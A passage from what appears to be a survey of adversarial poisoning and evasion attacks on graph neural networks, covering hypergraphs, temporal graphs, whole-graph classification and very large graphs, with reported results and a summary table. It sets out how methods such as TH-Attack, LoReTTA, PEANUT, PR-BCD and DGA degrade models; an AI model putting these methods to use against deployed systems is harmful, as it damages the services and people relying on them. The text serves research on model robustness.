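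| Random rewiring | about 32% | about 41% | about 39% |
| Blackknife | 84.3% | 69.0% | 63.0% |

Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons across five models. But some of the competing attacks were weak, since random rewiring beat HGAttack on two of the three graphs in this table. Keeping the number of neighbours fixed is also a mild restriction, because if a target has three neighbours, three rewirings can replace them all.

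Blackknife uses the true label of every target and the raw features of every node it may connect, so an attack on this kind of graph can evidently rely on both labels and features.

### Edges that join more than two nodes

In a hypergraph, one hyperedge can join any number of nodes, such as all of a paper's co-authors. An incidence matrix H replaces A, with a row for each node, a column for each hyperedge, and a 1 where the node belongs to the hyperedge. The usual task is still node classification, and the common test graphs have both labels and features.

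A poisoned ordinary graph cannot always be converted directly into a poisoned hypergraph. Suppose a hyperedge joins four authors. Written as ordinary edges, it becomes six pairs, and removing one author from the hyperedge removes three of those pairs. Metattack might remove just one pair, which does not correspond to any single change in the incidence matrix H. The natural counterpart of an edge flip is to change one entry of H. *HyperAttack* (2023) does this by adding a target node to hyperedges or removing it from them. It ranks the hyperedges by gradients taken from the victim model, so it is a white-box attack.

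TH-Attack, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Hypergraph Attack via Injecting Nodes into Pivotal Hyperedges*, introduced, adds new nodes to existing hyperedges before the victim trains. It looks for hyperedges containing a node that belongs to few others, since that node has few alternative sources of information. It then gives each new node features x that differ as much as possible from z, the sum of the features already in the hyperedge, by minimising

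$$\cos(x, z) + \lambda \max\big(\cos(x, z) - t,\; 0\big).$$

This loss uses features but no labels. He and colleagues state the usual two-level poisoning problem, but their attack never trains a surrogate to solve it.

TH-Attack reduced the accuracy of HGNN, a standard hypergraph network, from 76.4% to 36.1% on Cora, with new nodes limited to 5% of the original number. Accuracy fell only to 74.7% when nodes were added to random hyperedges, and to 74.4% when a version of the fast gradient attack chose the hyperedges. Most of TH-Attack's effect comes from its fake features. Accuracy was 61.8% without the component that generates them, but 41.2% without the search for vulnerable hyperedges. The attack did much less damage to CEGCN, which first turns hyperedges into ordinary pairs, reducing its accuracy from 74.8% to 67.3%.

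As written, both terms of the loss become smaller as the cosine falls, so both push the fake features away from the real ones. The second term therefore cannot keep the fake nodes inconspicuous, although He and colleagues describe it as a limit that does so. The only firm constraint is the number of new nodes.

### Edges with timestamps

A graph that changes over time is a list of events (u, v, t), in which nodes u and v interact at time t. The same pair can appear many times. The usual task is to predict future interactions, so later edges serve as labels and the nodes don't need class labels.

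In a temporal graph, the order of events limits where an edge can carry information. If a interacts with b at time 5, and b interacted with c at time 3, information about a can't reach c through b. Metattack doesn't choose a timestamp for the edges it flips, and a poorly chosen one could make a flip harmless. Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) add in *LoReTTA* that old changes lose influence as new edges arrive, and that the attacker can't see future edges.

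Some researchers have adapted existing algorithms by dividing time into snapshots. According to *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025), the TGA attack chooses changes at each timestamp separately, ignoring dependencies between timestamps, while TD-PGD extends PGD by accumulating gradients across snapshots. Both need full access to the model. T-SPEAR, a poisoning attack for continuous time, trains a surrogate to choose which edges to add, so surrogates can still be used in continuous time.

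LoReTTA avoids the cost of a surrogate. It scores each edge (u, v, t) with an ordinary measure, such as the degrees or similarity of its ends, calculated on the graph of all edges up to time t. It removes the highest-scoring edges and adds a fake one for each. It reads neither class labels nor node features, and it has no loss to maximise. Besides the budget, it follows three rules:

- The times of fake edges follow the same distribution as real ones.
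- Both ends of a fake edge must have been active around that time.
- Each node's number of interactions stays about the same.

Pal and colleagues measured damage by the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank a model gives the true partner. With a 30% budget, six times the usual 5%, LoReTTA lowered this score by an average of 29.5% over four datasets and four models. The 30% figure may also understate the changes, because the procedure removes a full budget of edges and then adds the same number.

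The choice of edges to remove seems to matter less than one would expect from the method. In one experiment, the attacker saw 80% of the training data and attacked TGN, a model that keeps a memory for each node. On a graph of Wikipedia edits, TGN scored 80.5% without an attack. Removing edges by degree lowered the score to 67.1%, but removing random ones lowered it further, to 62.6%. Only the similarity measures did more damage than random removal, and the best of them lowered the score to 58.3%. On a second graph, UCI, all the measures gave scores between 34% and 36.4%, and random removal gave 35.3%. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from the large budget and the fake edges.

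### Classifying whole graphs

Some tasks predict a class or a number for an entire graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic or how well it dissolves. The data consist of many small graphs, each with its own adjacency matrix and one label. Molecule datasets have node features such as atom type, but some social network datasets have none.

If the victim will be tested on graphs other than the poisoned one, the two-level idea still applies, but only through the model's weights. No edges connect a training graph to a test graph, so changing one cannot directly affect a prediction for the other. For a loss on the test graphs, the direct term of the meta-gradient is zero, and only the term that passes through training remains. Metattack's first-order version would therefore identify no edges to change. CLGA's loss would also need replacing, because it compares nodes, not graphs.

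Most attacks on this task avoid the problem by changing a graph after training. A percentage budget also allows few flips when graphs are small. In MUTAG, where molecules have about 20 bonds each, a 5% budget allows one flip. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) allows 20%, or about four flips. It runs GradArgmax and PR-BCD on whole graphs and also runs PR-BCD on single nodes, so the same algorithm can be used for both tasks if the loss is changed. Changes within the budget can still be implausible, since one new bond can make a molecule chemically impossible.

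Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, attack whole graphs by adding virtual nodes at inference, when the trained model makes its predictions. Their reasoning starts from the simplified GCN that Nettack uses as its surrogate, written here as $Z = S^2 X\Theta$, with S for the normalised adjacency matrix and Θ for the trained weights. Let $S_v$ hold the strengths of the links between real and virtual nodes. If the virtual nodes have features of zero and are not linked to each other, they contribute only new two-step routes, from one real node to a virtual node and on to another real node. The outputs of the real nodes then change by

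$$Z' - Z = S_v S_v^{\top} X\Theta.$$

For example, if two real nodes each have a link of strength 0.5 to the same virtual node, they gain a route of strength 0.25 between them.

The attacker does not know Θ, so PEANUT queries the model once and uses its outputs Z in place of XΘ. For a fixed total link strength, the links that change the outputs most are then given by the main eigenvector of $ZZ^{\top}$, which is the strongest pattern in the outputs. PEANUT removes negative link strengths and adds the nodes, without using gradients or repeated trials.

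With five virtual nodes, PEANUT raised a model's prediction error on the molecule collection ZINC from 0.73 to 1.75, while links of random strength raised it to 1.61. On AQSOL, a dataset on solubility in water, the error rose from 1.55 to 8.24 with PEANUT and to 9.68 with random links. The eigenvector therefore adds little on some data, and the main weakness is that the models accept weighted links to extra nodes at all. In graph classification, accuracy generally fell, but a larger budget did not always lower it further. PEANUT maximises the change in the outputs, and a large change can also move a prediction towards the correct class.

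*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) also measures damage by how far embeddings move, whatever the task. Its attack, Prob-PGD, adds or removes edges instead of adding nodes.

### What PEANUT's attacker has to know

PEANUT needs no labels, surrogate model, trained weights or informative features. Unlike Metattack, it has to query the victim model, because it starts from the victim's scores for every node. For whole-graph tasks, it needs the node embeddings that the model computes before combining them into a single embedding for the graph. Kohli and Sikdar have in mind systems that pass node embeddings between components, but many services would not reveal them.

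The attack also works for node classification. On Cora, adding virtual nodes equal in number to 5% of the real ones lowered the simplified GCN's accuracy from 86.9% to 45.3%, while random links lowered it to 53.6%. With only 1% added, both attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The damage depends heavily on how the model combines neighbours. GraphSAGE, which averages them, lost 3.1 points at the 5% budget when the virtual nodes' features were zeros, but 54.5 points when they were random. A Jaccard filter reduced the simplified GCN's loss to 0.4 points. If a model rejected weighted edges, the attacker would have to use a version of PEANUT with unweighted edges, which Kohli and Sikdar say needs improvement.

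### Very large graphs

A large ordinary graph changes neither the adjacency matrix nor the labels, only the cost. The table of gradients that Metattack and CLGA need, at four bytes per entry, takes up only about 29 MB for Cora's 2,708 nodes. For 170,000 nodes, about the size of the citation graph on which Metattack ran out of memory in the tests by Li and colleagues, it takes up

170,000² × 4 bytes ≈ 116 GB.

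The graph has 63 times as many nodes, which makes the table almost 4,000 times as large. Time is the other obstacle. If each node has ten neighbours on average, the graph has 850,000 edges, and a 5% budget means retraining a surrogate 42,500 times.

In 2021, Geisler and colleagues avoided the full table by working on one random block of node pairs at a time. Their attack PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) applies PGD's gradient and projection steps to the pairs in the block, keeps those with useful values, replaces the rest with new random pairs, and repeats. A greedy version, GR-BCD, instead flips the best pairs in each block immediately. Memory use now depends on the size of the block. The gradients for a block of a million pairs take 4 MB, but the block covers only about 0.007% of the 14 billion pairs in a graph of 170,000 nodes. The method never examines most pairs,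 so it relies on there being many harmful ones. It also keeps the model's weights fixed, which avoids retraining but loses the part of the gradient that made Metattack strong.

The Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA), which Liu and colleagues proposed in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, saves time in a different way. It trains a surrogate once on the clean graph and gives every pair of nodes an adjustable probability of having an edge. Each round then has three steps:

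1. Draw a sparse graph from the probabilities, with a few neighbours per node.
2. Take one training step on that graph, starting from the surrogate's original weights, as a cheap imitation of poisoning.
3. Use the gradient of the attack loss to adjust the probabilities.

At the end, DGA compares the probabilities with the original edges and chooses all its flips from the largest differences. It never retrains after a flip, and its running time does not grow with the budget.

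DGA is relatively strong when it can change only a few edges. With 1% of Cora's edges changed, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 79.9%, while Meta-Self lowered it to 82.1%. With 5% changed, Meta-Self did more damage. On PolBlogs, Meta-Self did more damage at both 1% and 5%.

The largest of the three graphs in these tests had 2,485 nodes, though Liu and colleagues say that DGA adapts easily to large graphs. DGA removes the retraining, but the method as described still stores a probability for every pair of nodes, which again means 116 GB for 170,000 nodes. A poisoning attack at that size would have to combine DGA's shortened training with something like Geisler's blocks. *EvA* (2025) instead searches for edge flips with an evolutionary algorithm, which the paper presents as suitable for large graphs and for new attack objectives.

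### Obstacles by setting

The last three columns show what happens if an attacker tries to reuse an ordinary poisoned graph, the published Metattack or CLGA algorithm, or only the two-level idea.

| Setting | In place of one 0/1 matrix | In place of node classes | Poisoned graph | Published algorithm | Two-level idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Entries of −1, 0 and 1 | Signs of edges | Fails: new edges have no sign | Fails: wrong surrogate and flip rule | Works, as in FlipAttack |
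| Heterogeneous | One matrix per relation | Classes of one node type | Fails: flips may join types that no relation links | Fails: one matrix and one feature length | Possible with a surrogate that separates relations |
| Hypergraph | Incidence matrix | No change | Fails: one pair may match no change to a hyperedge | Fails: flips pairs, not memberships | Possible with a hypergraph surrogate |
| Changing over time | List of timestamped edges | Later edges | Fails: flips have no time | Fails: ignores the order of events | Possible, but costly and limited by unseen future edges |
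| Whole graphs | One matrix per graph | One class or number per graph | Fails: the victim classifies other graphs | Fails: losses compare or classify nodes | Possible, but only through the trained weights |
| Very large | No change, but too large to store densely | No change | Usable, if the attacker can produce one | Fails: memory and repeated training | Needs sampled pairs and shortened training |
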